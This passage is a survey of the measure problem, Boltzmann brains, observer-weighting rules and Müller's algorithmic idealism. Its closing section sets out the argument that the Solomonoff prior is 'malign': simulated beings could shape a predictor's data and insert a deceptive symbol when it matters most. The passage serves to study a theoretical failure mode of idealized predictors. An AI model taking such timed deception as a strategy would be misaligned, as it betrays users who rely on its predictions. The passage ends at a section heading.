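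Even a mild preference for youth can shift a sleeper's odds on a fair coin. Suppose every new universe in the toy model contains the same number of sleepers, and a fair coin decides whether each one wakes after one step or two. To wake at the same time as a one-step sleeper, a two-step sleeper must have fallen asleep a step earlier, when half as many universes were forming. Among everyone who wakes before the cutoff, one-step sleepers outnumber two-step sleepers by 2 to 1. A sleeper who uses these counts should give the two durations even odds before falling asleep but favor the one-step sleep by 2 to 1 on waking, although the coin was fair and waking was certain.

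The count leaves out sleepers who reach the cutoff before they wake. *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* treats the cutoff as something an observer can literally run into. With a proper-time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second. Guth and Vanchurin say the effects of a scale-factor cutoff would be undetectable, but that these effects still raise questions about whether the probabilities are consistent.

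Cosmologists have not agreed on a solution to the measure problem. Janssen still calls it unsolved, and *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) reports no consensus on a natural measure. However, *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, although its own model avoids the most serious part of the problem because every region ends in the same vacuum state. *Counting AdS Vacua* (2025) counts states of string theory but does not address how to turn such a count into a prediction. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) treats the loss of predictive power as a difficulty for inflation itself.

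### Boltzmann brains

A count of observers may also include some that formed by random fluctuation instead of evolving. If the expansion of our universe keeps accelerating, the stars will burn out and the black holes will evaporate, but empty space will keep a tiny temperature T, measured here in units of energy. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) gives T as about 2 × 10^-34 electronvolts. A random fluctuation of energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). For a brain of 1.4 kilograms, that factor is roughly one in 10^(10^69).

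If the vacuum is stable, there is unlimited time for random fluctuations to form brains, and infinitely many of these Boltzmann brains will appear. Most will be confused and dissolve almost at once, but some will happen to have exactly the memories of a cosmologist on Earth.

If you accept a theory that implies that Boltzmann brains with your memories vastly outnumber evolved observers with the same memories, you should conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. But you accept the theory because you remember telescopes, data and calculations, and a Boltzmann brain's memories of these are accidents. If the theory is true, you have lost your reasons for believing it. Sean Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that physicists might therefore reject a cosmological model that agrees with every observation.

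Waiting a second to see whether the world dissolves doesn't settle whether we are Boltzmann brains, because concluding that the world is still here relies on a memory of the previous second, which a Boltzmann brain could also have. Azhar and colleagues agree that a theory dominated by Boltzmann brains conflicts with what we seem to observe. But they doubt Don Page's argument that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to refute such theories, because it seems to need a reader who could check it even as a Boltzmann brain.

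They reject these theories for a different reason. Suppose you give equal probability to a theory in which everyone in your present state of mind evolved and one in which only one in a trillion did.

| | You evolved | You are a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| First theory is true | 50% | 0% |
| Second theory is true | 1 in 2 trillion | Just under 50% |

Science is possible only if you evolved, and if you did, the first theory is almost certainly true. Azhar and colleagues conclude that the second theory is useless to scientists, without claiming that it is false. Its uselessness is a good reason not to work on it, but doesn't settle what a predictor should expect, because the theory still has half the probability.

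Physicists have also looked for ways to limit the number of Boltzmann brains. Page suggested in 2008 that the vacuum might decay within billions of years, before brains could accumulate. Their share of observers also depends on the cutoff used for counting. The proper-time cutoff keeps brains from dominating but fails because of the youngness paradox, while the scale-factor cutoff gives a finite ratio of brains to evolved observers that may be large or small. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) argues that brains are exponentially rare in a comoving description of the universe. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) considers a universe that repeats itself. Brains stay in the minority there only if the cycle is short enough, and the paper's estimate of a plausible cycle is much too long.

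### A rule for finite universes

Azhar and colleagues mainly address a question that would remain even if every count were finite. They assume a theory that assigns a probability to each possible complete history of the universe. These are third-person probabilities in Srednicki and Hartle's sense. To test the theory, an observer needs first-person probabilities for what she herself will see.

Their rule starts from her subjective state, which is everything she believes at a given instant about herself and her surroundings, whether true or not. Imagine a very long list of universes drawn at random with the theory's probabilities. Under the principle of self-locating indifference, she should reason as though she were a random pick from all the observers on the list who are in that state. The probability that she lives in universe U is then

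P(U) · n(U) / Σ P(V) · n(V),

where P(U) is the theory's probability for U, n(U) is the number of times an observer in U is in her subjective state, and the sum runs over all possible universes V.

For example, suppose one universe has a probability of 1/3 and contains one matching observer, who is about to have a heart attack. Another has a probability of 2/3 and contains two, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. Of 300 universes drawn from the list, about 100 will be the first universe, with 100 matching observers in total, and about 200 will be the second, with 400. About 300 of these 500 observers will have a heart attack, so the observer should give herself a 60% chance of one.

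Other rules use a wider group of observers. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) proposes that observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from everyone in their "reference class", but he leaves open how to define the class. Azhar and colleagues include only observers in the same subjective state, so they don't have to decide whether Neanderthals, for instance, count as observers like us.

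### One observer or a thousand

Suppose a theory allows two equally probable universes. The small one contains one observer in your subjective state, and the large one contains 1,000. Azhar and colleagues' rule gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that you are in the large one. In *The Observer Strikes Back* and other work, James Hartle and his collaborators weight each universe that contains at least one such observer only by the universe's own probability, which gives odds of 1 to 1.

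Azhar and colleagues derive their answer by numbering the matching observers in each universe. If someone outside the universe told you that you were number 1, they argue, the odds between the universes should be even, because each contains exactly one observer with that number. Without being told, you are equally likely to have any number from 1 to 1,000 if you are in the large universe. Each of these possibilities is as probable as being the only observer in the small universe, so you are 1,000 times as likely to be in the large universe as in the small one.

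Someone who starts from odds of 1 to 1 must reject the first step. They think being number 1 is certain in the small universe and has a probability of 1/1,000 in the large one, so learning your number should move the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favor of the small universe. The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Azhar and colleagues accept the answer of one third.

They also argue that their principle maximizes the expected share of observers who are right. They borrow an example from Alexander Vilenkin, in which everyone at a conference wears a hat they can't see. The hats are 80% white and 20% black, and everyone must bet on the color of their own. If everyone assumes they are typical and bets on white, 80% win, whereas about half win if they bet at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of those who always bet on white are ahead.

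A similar calculation applies to experiments. Suppose many observers measure the same quantity with a typical error of 1%. Some assume they are atypical and that their readings will be 10% too high, so they correct for this. An observer who makes no correction has a 95% chance of getting within 2% of the true value, while one who makes the correction has a chance of about 3 in 10^15.

This is convincing for observers within one universe, but it doesn't settle the odds between universes. If everyone guesses "large", they are all right in the large universe and all wrong in the small one, and guessing "small" reverses this. Since the two universes are equally probable, the expected share of correct observers is one half either way. Guessing "large" does better only if we pool the observers from both universes, which gives 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,001. But the two sides disagree about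 whether to pool them, so the weighting has to rest on the argument from numbered observers.

The paper leaves several problems for later. It covers only finite universes, in the hope that its principle will extend to infinite ones once somebody solves the measure problem. It doesn't explain how to do the calculations in practice, and it describes observers in classical terms, without quantum branches. It also leaves open whether a state of mind that lasts longer should count for more.

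### The presumptuous philosopher

In Bostrom's well-known objection to favoring theories with many observers, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary. He argues that we are far more likely to exist if there are more observers, so our existence makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as probable. This seems absurd, and it would let anyone make a theory more probable by adding observers to it.

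Azhar and colleagues agree that the philosopher's conclusion is absurd, but reply that their rule only weights the possible universes within a single theory and leaves the prior probabilities of theories unchanged. The philosopher's theory therefore gains no advantage from its huge population.

The reply works only if there is a clear difference between two theories and two possibilities within one theory. Suppose one physicist says that a random event early in the big bang produced either the small universe or the large one, with equal probability. Another says that the laws fixed the outcome, but gives equal probability to two sets of laws, one for each universe. By the reply's reasoning, the first physicist should give odds of 1,000 to 1 and the second odds of 1 to 1, although they expect the same universes with the same probabilities. This difference is hard to justify for a predictor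 who weighs laws and chance events in the same unit.

### Whether we should assume we are typical

In a 2007 paper that Azhar and colleagues discuss at length, Hartle and Srednicki attack the assumption of typicality more directly. They say we commit a "selection fallacy" if we reason as though a physical process had picked us at random when we have no evidence of such a process. In their view, all we know is that the universe contains our data at least once.

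Bostrom had already shown that, on that view of the evidence, no measurement could favor one theory of the background radiation's temperature over another if the universe is large enough. Chance would produce an observer with any given record, so someone would be certain to record 2.7 degrees whether the true temperature was 2.7 or 3.1 degrees. Bostrom concludes that our evidence must be that *we* made the observation, which is much more probable if most observers make it.

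Azhar and colleagues answer the charge of a selection fallacy with a thought experiment about clones. Someone makes five identical clones of a sleeping person and puts them in rooms numbered in the order of their creation. Each clone also receives a randomly drawn number from 1 to 5. No random process assigned the room numbers, so by Hartle and Srednicki's reasoning a clone could assign odds to the drawn number but not to the room number. Yet bets on the two numbers have the same results. Suppose a correct guess wins $10, a wrong one loses $1, and each clone is cloned again for 100 rounds. Then 99.77% of the clones come out ahead with either kind of bet. Even if all the clones pooled their records, they could not tell which numbers came from the draw.

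Hartle and Srednicki also imagine a theory that predicts intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere who greatly outnumber humans. They argue that it would be ridiculous to reject this theory just because it makes humans atypical. Azhar and colleagues agree, but their principle applies only to observers in the same subjective state, which excludes Jupiter's inhabitants because we already know that we don't live there.

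In their own version, the "Jovians" are people on Earth with an undetectable gene. Under Theory A, 100 billion people have the gene and 100 million don't. Under Theory B, there are only the 100 million without it. A patient takes a drug that cures carriers but makes everyone else worse, and the patient gets worse. The probability of this is 1/1,001 under Theory A and 1 under Theory B, so the odds shift by a factor of 1,001 in favor of Theory B. Here, it seems reasonable to draw a conclusion about a whole population by assuming that one person is typical.

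But it also depends on treating A and B as separate theories. If they were two equally probable universes within one theory, Azhar and colleagues' rule would favor A by 1,001 to 1 before the treatment, because A contains 1,001 times as many people. The treatment would bring the odds back to even, because the patient would then know that she lacks the gene, and both universes contain the same number of people without it.

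Srednicki and Hartle later accepted that their 2007 method could not discriminate between theories in a very large universe. They proposed testing each theory together with a xerographic distribution, a separate assumption about which copy of our data is ours. They can then keep a theory dominated by Boltzmann brains by assuming that we are close to a big bang. Azhar and colleagues object that this freedom could rescue almost any theory. For example, to predict a background temperature of 5 degrees, one would only have to assume we live in one of the rare places where it is 5 degrees.

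### Using addresses instead of counts

A universal prior supplies a xerographic distribution that nobody has to choose for each theory. Its weights for addresses have a finite sum, so infinitely many observers can share them without a cutoff. Each bit needed to state an assumption that puts us in special places also halves a hypothesis's weight. This limits the freedom that worries Azhar and colleagues, although not by much if the special places have a short description, as "near a big bang" probably does.

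Rules that resemble different cutoffs can then compete as parts of different programs. Suppose the pocket universes in the toy model last much longer than 1,000 steps. One program picks a moment on a clock for the whole cosmos, then a universe that exists at that moment. Half of those universes are new, a quarter are one step old and so on, so universes 1,000 steps old get only 2^-1001 of the weight. A second program picks a universe first and then its age. With the code used earlier for places in infinite space, an age of 1,000 takes 19 bits, which gives it a weight of 2^-19. Observers who find that their universe is 1,000 steps old should therefore favor the second program by a factor of 2^982. The evidence against the proper-time cutoff thus also supports a better rule, if that rule's program is short enough.

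Boltzmann brains matter less under this weighting. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that observers who use a universal prior will believe they are ordinary even in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, so cosmologists shouldn't judge a model by how many it contains. One way to see why is to compare the addresses that locate each kind of observer. The history of an evolved observer's world explains much of what she remembers, but a Boltzmann brain's memories have no such explanation, so its address has to pick it out from a vast number of disordered brains. That may take about as many bits as listing the memories. This argument assumes that the evolved observer's address, including the bits that specify her quantum branch, is much shorter. Markus Müller's theory doesn't posit worlds and reaches its answer with a different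 argument.

When addresses are weighted by description length, the disputed odds between a universe with one observer and a universe with a thousand depend on whether it is shorter to specify a place or to specify an observer directly, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. If the two universes are equally large, specifying places gives Azhar and colleagues' odds of 1,000 to 1, while specifying observers directly gives roughly the even odds of Hartle's group.

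## Müller's proposal to do without worlds

Markus Müller, a physicist at the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna, starts with the observer, whereas cosmologists who count observers and theorists who weigh observers' addresses start with one or more worlds and then look for the observer inside. In *Law without law* (2019), he takes an observer's present state as basic and uses universal induction to determine the probabilities of the next one. He tries to derive the appearance of physical laws and an external world without assuming either.

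Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, motivates this proposal with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and simulate her on a computer after her death. She asks her doctor, a former physicist, whether she will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is nothing to be uncertain about, because the only facts are that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a program later. No experiment could settle the question for anyone else, because the simulated person will say "yes, I woke up" whether or not the patient did.

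Müller thinks the patient's question must have at least a probabilistic answer, since she is about to find out. He argues that physics fails to provide such answers in other cases too, such as when someone makes many copies of a person. Readers who agree with the doctor won't think physics is missing an answer, and much of the case for Müller's theory depends on which side is right.

### Two postulates

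Müller calls his framework algorithmic idealism. It has two postulates:

- There is a countably infinite set of patterns, called self states, that one can be at a given moment. Your self state determines everything there is to say about you at that moment, including your subjective past and future.
- From your present self state x you always move on to some other self state y, and to you the move looks like a random experiment. The likelihood of each y is what a universal method of induction would predict from x.

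A self state includes your experiences and all your memories, conscious or not. It doesn't include the craters on the far side of the Moon, unless you have seen a picture of them. Self states resemble the observer-moments of UDASSA, the theory closest to Müller's. One of Dai's complaints about UDASSA was that it only gives each moment a weight and doesn't link the moments into a life, a link that Müller postulates.

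He also denies that a self state has a location. If ten brains contain the pattern that you are, then in his view there is no fact about which of the ten is you. *Realism about the external world* compares the self state to the number five, which is not the fingers of either hand, although each hand has five.

Müller means the likelihoods as objective chances, not beliefs. He gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. Its nervous system may contain enough information to predict a fall, so its next state is likely to be one of falling, even though the insect can't hold beliefs or calculate probabilities.

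### A state as a string of bits

The postulates don't specify what the patterns are or which method of induction to use. In Müller's first mathematical version, the bit model, each self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s. An observer in state x moves next to x0 or x1, and the chance of adding the bit b is

P(xb)/P(x),

where P is the universal prior M, rescaled so that the two chances add up to 1. If P gives the string 0110 a probability of 0.04 and the string 01101 a probability of 0.03, an observer in state 0110 has a three in four chance of moving to 01101.

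Solomonoff used essentially the same formula to predict a sequence from an unknown process. In the bit model there is no such process, and P is itself the law governing the sequence. No computer has to run anything either, since the machines only define the numbers.

A string in this model can only grow, so each state contains a complete record of the earlier ones and an observer never forgets. Müller calls the postulates deficient for this reason and offers them as an approximation for observers whose memory loss is negligible, which is a considerable idealization of a human being.

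### What every machine agrees on

The values of P depend on the reference machine. Müller lets you choose any universal machine, as long as you keep using the same one, and counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every choice.

This excludes most statements about particular numbers. For any given state and almost any probability, some machine gives the next bit that probability of being a 1, so "the chance of a 1 is 70%" is not a prediction. But regularities tend to last under every machine. If a program can check whether a state has some property, such as "at least nine tenths of the bits are 1s", and the property can always continue to hold, then the chance of an exception after it has held n times in a row approaches zero as n grows. The sum of these chances over all n is finite.

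Müller compares this step to the one from classical to quantum physics. Classical physics determines what will happen, quantum theory gives only the chances, and his theory gives only a set of possible chances. He suggests that nature contains nothing more exact. The comparison seems too favorable to his theory, because a physicist can check a 50% chance by repeating an experiment, while Müller's theory predicts that a regularity will continue only after it has held "long enough", and how long that is depends on the machine.

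Ignoring the choice of machine also removes some of the arbitrariness in how bits encode a state. Swapping all the 0s and 1s, for example, leaves the set of allowed priors the same, because a universal machine that swaps the symbols in its output is still universal. Müller proves that the set also stays the same under every re-encoding that a program can carry out and reverse, as long as the re-encoding preserves the order in which the bits arrive. He compares encodings to the coordinate systems of general relativity, which physicists can exchange without changing the physics.

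### How an external world appears

The main theorem of *Law without law* concerns any computable measure μ, meaning a rule that gives every string a probability and that some program can calculate to any accuracy. It states that

P{ P(b|x₁…xₙ) − μ(b|x₁…xₙ) → 0 for both values of b } ≥ 2^-K(μ),

where x₁…xₙ is the observer's state after n bits and K(μ) is the length of the shortest code that makes the reference machine generate μ. In words, an observer who starts from the empty string has a chance of at least 2^-K(μ) of living through a sequence in which their true chances come ever closer to those given by μ. The theorem assumes that the sequence never ends and that the observer never forgets.

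The proof combines Solomonoff's convergence theorem with the dominance property of the universal prior. The theorem gives a set S of endless sequences on which the predictions of M approach those of μ, and μ assigns this set a probability of 1. On the same sequences, the probability that M loses to programs that stop printing shrinks to zero, so the predictions of the rescaled P also approach those of μ. Dominance means that P gives every string at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. The same inequality holds for sets of endless sequences, so P gives S a probability of at least 2^-K(μ).

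This looks like an external world because of how the short program that generates μ works. The program reads random bits, does calculations that may be very complicated, and occasionally prints a bit of the observer's state. An observer called Alice can't calculate P, but she can model this process and use the model to predict her next bits. She will find that the process follows simple laws with some randomness. If she reconstructs its past, she should find earlier and simpler stages, back to a compact beginning, because a computation with a short program starts that way. Müller suggests that she might call this beginning the Big Bang.

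According to the theory, this process is a tool for predicting what Alice will see, and she isn't inside it. Being hit by a brick in it will still hurt her just as much as if she were.

A process that predicts Alice's bits must include a way to pick them out of everything else it computes. K(μ) therefore counts the length of both the laws and Alice's address, the same total that Hutter uses to compare theories. Müller thus recovers the usual preference for short laws and short addresses without assuming a world in which Alice is located.

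Müller writes that observers will see simple laws "with high probability", but his theorem gives only a lower bound of 2^-K(μ) on the chance of converging to each computable measure μ, and that bound is usually tiny. He doesn't know whether the chance of converging to some computable measure or other is 1.

The guaranteed minimum chance is also largest for worlds much simpler than ours. If the code for a fair coin takes 10 bits, an observer who starts from nothing has at least a one in 1,024 chance of ending up with endless noise. On Hutter's rough figures, our laws and one person's address take about 16,100 bits, so the guaranteed chance is only 2^-16,100. The theory does better if the observer already has a state like ours, since noise is a very poor explanation of a lifetime of orderly memories. But it then assumes that someone has such a state, much as UDASSA has trouble explaining why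 you aren't the number 3.

### Whether two observers share a world

Alice's world may contain a pattern that she calls Bob. Her laws give the probability that she will see something happen to him, such as Bob watching the sun rise tomorrow. The probability that Bob himself will experience it comes from applying P to his state. In ordinary physics these two probabilities are the same, but Müller has to prove that they agree.

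His proof assumes that a program can read Bob's state from Alice's world at every moment after some starting time. From one moment to the next, the state must either stay the same or gain one bit, and it must be certain never to stop growing permanently. The chances that Alice's world gives Bob then form a computable measure. By Solomonoff's theorem, the difference between these chances and Bob's own tends to zero as his state grows, with probability 1 according to Alice's laws.

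The agreement can fail if Bob's state is too simple. Suppose it takes 16,000 bits to describe the laws of Alice's world and Bob's address in it, but only 500 bits to describe Bob's state. A program that stores this state and then continues in some other way might need only 520 bits. That program would outweigh Alice's world by a factor of at least 2^15,480, so Bob's next experience would probably have nothing to do with what Alice sees him do. Müller calls such a Bob a probabilistic zombie. He argues for this but doesn't formally prove it, and he expects typical adults to be far too complex to be zombies for one another.

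Death also breaks the assumptions. If a meteorite is 99% likely to hit Bob, Alice should expect to see him die. But under the postulates every state has a next one, so Bob's own sequence of states can't end. Müller calls this subjective immortality. In the bit model, Bob would survive with all his memories, which Müller thinks is probably an artifact of leaving out forgetting.

Müller draws the stranger conclusion that running a closed simulation, one that takes no input from outside, doesn't change a simulated person's chances of suffering. On his theory, the best explanation of her states is eventually the simulation program itself, which exists as a piece of mathematics whether or not anyone runs it. Once the programmers start talking to her, her states also depend on their world, and what they do to her matters. Anyone less than certain of Müller's theory would be wise not to rely on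 the claim about closed simulations.

### The answer to Boltzmann brains

Müller's test case is a universe with one ordinary Bob, on a planet, and 10^90 Boltzmann brains, which formed by random fluctuations and are in exactly Bob's state. Counting bodies suggests odds of 10^90 to 1 that Bob will shortly see chaos. Müller replies that Bob is his state, so he can't ask which of these bodies he is. He can only ask which bits will come next, and P gives their probabilities regardless of how many brains there are.

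To show that P favors life on the planet, Müller considers programs that follow a Boltzmann brain through the universe. One kind searches at random for any observer and then follows it. Such a program may be short, but it finds Bob's exact state only by an enormous coincidence. Another kind searches for Bob's state in particular, but it must contain a full description of that state.

Suppose the state has a million bits, and explaining it by the planet takes 16,000 bits for the laws and address and 400,000 bits of chance. Either way of following a Boltzmann brain takes about a million bits of law or chance, which is about 584,000 more. Even if each of the 10^90 brains made a separate contribution of this size, together they would reduce that gap by only 299 bits.

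*Realism about the external world* gives a simpler intuition. A Boltzmann brain's surroundings are random, so nothing in the brain helps compress what it will see next, and each chaotic future y is very unlikely.

That can't be the whole explanation, because one short program that copies random input covers all the chaotic futures together. Their total weight stays small because specifying the switch takes extra bits, as it does for any law that changes on a set date. The paper notes that its intuition is not the exact argument, which concerns whether some short law makes both the present state and its continuation typical.

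If Müller is right, cosmologists can't reject a model on the grounds that it contains too many Boltzmann brains. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland reach the same conclusion using a universal prior, while still assuming that an external world exists.

### McQueen's objections

Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher at Chapman University, believes in an external physical world. In July 2026, he and Müller published *Realism about the external world* as an adversarial collaboration, a joint paper in which opponents try to resolve their disagreement or at least locate it. They had agreed in advance that the collaboration would succeed if either McQueen conceded that the theory could answer an objection with new and non-obvious arguments, or Müller conceded that it needed revision or new concepts.

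McQueen objects that nobody has said what the framework's chances are chances of. Moving from one self state to another seems to require a "you" that makes the move. He borrows two accounts of the self from the philosopher Derek Parfit and argues that neither fits.

On the Ego Theory, selves exist in addition to self states and jump between them. There would then be a definite number of selves, but Müller's answer to Boltzmann brains relies on there being no way to count them. There would also be states without a self. If a relative you were talking to jumped to the state of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain, you would go on seeing an ordinary conversation, even though your relative was no longer there. Similarly, if surgeons divided a patient's brain and put the halves in two bodies, the patient would have about an even chance of becoming either person. One of the two would therefore have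 no self, and nobody could tell which.

According to the Bundle Theory, a self is only a convenient name for a series of connected states. McQueen argues that the connections come from a body's continuous path through space and time, which abstract strings don't have. Psychological continuity doesn't single out one series, because your present state could be followed by one in which you read the next sentence, reread this one, or throw the page away. A self also can't be a series of likely transitions, because then nothing unlikely could happen to anyone.

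The bit model does contain one connection between states that McQueen doesn't discuss. Each string includes all its predecessors, so every state has exactly one past, though it has more than one possible future. A self could be a chain of such states. But the chain requires that the observer never forget anything, which is the assumption Müller most wants to drop.

Müller replies that his theory needs no selves. Suppose a machine copies Alice, then copies both copies, and so on for n rounds, which leaves 2^n people who remember being her. He regards them all as equally real, and equally conscious if their states are conscious. Alice can use P to work out what to expect, but no fact about the world determines which of them she became. Some copies will have such unusual histories that they reject the theory, just as a lottery winner may doubt that winning is unlikely.

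Müller adds that physicists use the Born rule successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. They can because repeated experiments test the rule. But no outsider can test Müller's most distinctive predictions, about copying and simulation, by repetition, and according to the paper's joint verdict, this weakens the comparison with the Born rule. His position is close to the Everettian view, in which every outcome also happens to someone, and Adlam and Barandes's question about what the probabilities refer to applies to his position as well.

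McQueen's other objection concerns Boltzmann brains. Müller's insect carries information about the table's edge without being aware of it. A Boltzmann brain's state might likewise include traces of the hot chaos around it, perhaps in the outer layers of the cortex. Its disintegration would then be predictable, and so not improbable. Excluding such traces from the state just to avoid this result would be ad hoc.

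Müller accepts that part of an observer's state can be unconscious and can lead to surprises. But he denies that the unconscious part would contain such traces in a typical Boltzmann brain. The vast majority of fluctuations that produce a given state are maximally disordered in every other respect, and the parts of a maximally disordered system carry no information about one another. So neither the conscious nor the unconscious part of the brain's state would carry information about its surroundings.

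This answers McQueen on his own terms, but it relies on what most Boltzmann brains are like, and under Müller's theory their numbers are irrelevant. Someone who knows only the conscious part of their state still needs a way to assign odds to the rest. P gives the chances from a complete state, and Müller hasn't yet said how to use it with an incomplete one.

The joint verdict is that both objections are valid but neither requires a change to the postulates. Müller concedes that he has to develop the meaning of the chances further, and that he wrote too little in his earlier papers about the parts of a state that its owner can't access. McQueen doesn't withdraw either objection in the paper, which leaves readers to judge the replies.

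### Uncertain laws without uncertain worlds

A physicist comparing two theories usually combines two kinds of weight, a degree of belief in each set of laws and the chances those laws give to events. In Müller's theory, both are chances given by a single distribution P. Which laws an observer ends up with is partly random, like the result of a measurement. This gives a clear reason to treat a bit that specifies the laws the same way as a bit that specifies the observer's branch. It also means that as long as an observer's state fits two sets of laws equally well, there may be no fact about which set is true.

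But Müller's theory often doesn't determine how likely either set is. In the earlier example, Theory 2 had a 10-bit advantage over Theory 1, or odds of 1,024 to 1. Another reference machine could reverse that, and Müller counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds on every machine. A physicist comparing the two theories today would still have to pick a machine and calculate as before. Müller's proposal removes the question of how to weigh worlds, but it keeps the universal prior that weighed them and makes it a law of nature.

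Müller's proposal also rests on an assumption about how states are encoded. His invariance theorem covers re-encodings that a program can carry out, but applying it requires first specifying which encodings of a brain, or of any other pattern, count as computable. Müller admits that we have no idea what it means for the map from self states to strings to be computable. He assumes that a program can translate between any two acceptable maps. If no program could, regularities that were simple under one map might have no short description under the other, and the theory would predict different futures for the same observer.

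The theory also does not yet explain why our laws are quantum. If the Born rule holds, it is because the measure that an observer converges to happens to contain it. Müller hopes that a version of the theory with forgetting will explain more, and he gives a speculative example. Alice runs a Bell test in a world with only local causes. In half of the runs, she returns to exactly the state she was in before the run. Her setting and a hidden variable determine which runs are erased in this way. Because her future depends only on her present state, she can never notice the erasure, and she remembers only the other runs.

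In those runs the correlations exceed Bell's limit, although Alice still can't use them to send signals. On the usual scale, local causes allow a value of at most 2 and quantum theory allows about 2.83. Alice's value is 4, so such forgetting could produce stronger correlations than quantum theory permits. Something else would have to explain why the correlations we observe don't exceed 2.83.

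## Universes whose inhabitants simulate the predictor

Some universes in a universal prior may contain inhabitants who try to change a predictor's forecasts. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), Christiano argued that very short programs can compute universes with room for intelligent life, and that the inhabitants might realize that their behavior affects what a user of the universal prior expects to see. Mark Xu restated the argument with examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), where "malign" means that beings with their own aims could shape the predictions.

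### Predicting a typist through another universe

Xu asks which programs could predict what a certain person will type next. A program might simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning. The universe's early state is much simpler than the Earth's present state, so the program that simulates the entire universe may be the shortest, and the universal prior doesn't penalize its long running time. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and print what they report about the typist.

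The shortest program for a task is often roundabout like this. Xu invents a language called python^10, which is ordinary Python except that you have to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost anything in python^10 is therefore to type exec, repeating each letter ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotes. Similarly, if another universe has simpler laws than ours, the shortest description of the typist might go through its inhabitants.

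Conway's Game of Life shows how simple such laws can be. It is a grid of cells, each live or dead, and a cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbors are live. Xu expects some starting patterns would eventually lead to evolution and beings with preferences. The program also needs a rule for turning the grid into a string of symbols, such as printing the state of one particular cell every million steps.

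Beings on the grid could discover the laws of their universe and notice that a very short program computes it. They could then work out which cells the shortest reading rules would pick, simulate other universes, and look for predictors who use the universal prior. If they write one predictor's record into those cells, symbol by symbol, the program that computes their universe and reads those cells will fit that predictor's evidence. They can then write a false next symbol whenever they choose.

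On a small scale, we could also control the output of a program that simulates our universe. Xu imagines one that, starting in the year 2100, prints a 1 for each hour in which there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 for each hour in which there isn't. We could control what it prints by moving iron. This rule for reading output from the simulation is too long to have much weight in the prior, but a civilization that fully understood its physics could look for shorter ones.

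Xu argues that a program can mislead the predictor without containing an instruction to do so. The program contains only the other universe's laws, its starting state and a reading rule, and the deception follows from these, just as the evolution of the inhabitants does. The deception therefore adds no bits that would lower the program's weight, whereas a law that changes on a set date needs extra bits for the change.

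The simpler universe doesn't have to exist, because the universal prior gives weight to programs whether or not anyone runs them. But it is less clear that merely possible inhabitants have a reason to act. Christiano accepts that their choices matter only if the predictor's reasoning about them reflects what they would choose. The argument therefore depends on decision theory as well as program lengths.

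### The comparison in bits

The direct hypothesis is that the data come from our universe. It needs L bits for our laws and A bits for the address, including the instructions for turning physical states into the predictor's data. The simulation hypothesis needs L′ bits for the other universe, R bits for its reading rule, W bits for the chance that the inhabitants take part, and T bits for their choice of our record over all the others they might copy. The simulation hypothesis has more weight if

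L′ + R + W + T < L + A.

Quantum noise adds about the same number of bits to both sides of the comparison, because inhabitants who simulate our universe can't know which branch's record to copy, so they have to spread their efforts over the branches.

The figures in the following table are illustrative. The 16,000 bits for our laws come from Hutter's rough estimate, and the 1,000 bits for the address are invented. For the other universe, Xu guesses 4 bytes for the Game of Life in a favorable language, 8 for the starting pattern and 2 for the reading rule, then rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The table assumes that one civilization in a thousand takes part.

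| Bits needed for | Direct hypothesis | Simulation with a trillion equal targets | Simulation with targets weighted as in the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 16,000 | 112 | 112 |
| Finding and reading the data | 1,000 | 16 | 16 |
| Taking part | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Choosing our record | 0 | 40 | 17,000 |
| Total | 17,000 | 178 | 17,138 |

If the inhabitants choose among only a trillion records, the simulation hypothesis gets vastly more weight than the direct hypothesis. If they instead spread their efforts over all universes and addresses as the universal prior does, picking out our record takes the same 17,000 bits under either hypothesis. The simulation hypothesis then needs 138 more bits than the direct one, to account for the inhabitants' own universe and their decision to take part.

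The inhabitants have no reason to copy records that nobody will use. If useful records make up a fraction f of the prior's weight, ignoring the rest saves them log2(1/f) bits. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that favors the inhabitants, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, which wouldn't be enough here. But Xu's fractions apply only to decisions that already rely on the universal prior. Most addresses lead to dust or empty space, so ignoring them could easily save another hundred bits, though nobody knows how to estimate f.

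A program can also restrict its targets without relying on inhabitants to choose them. It could search through universes for records that someone will use in important predictions, then continue those records truthfully. In a discussion with Christiano, a critic guessed that writing this restriction directly would take about 30 bits, compared with 96 bits for a program whose inhabitants evolve, apply the restriction themselves and later deceive the predictor. Christiano thought that "an important prediction" would be harder to define in a program than some pattern that inhabitants could deliberately create. Neither of them could calculate the lengths.

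Xu says the argument needs only one suitable universe, not a general tendency among civilizations. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, but the universe must still be simple enough for its program to compete with every other program that fits the data.

The bound on a predictor's total error gives only limited protection. The predictor discards a simulation program as soon as it prints a wrong symbol, but the program's inhabitants would time that error for when it mattered most.

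### Whether the inhabitants could control the output

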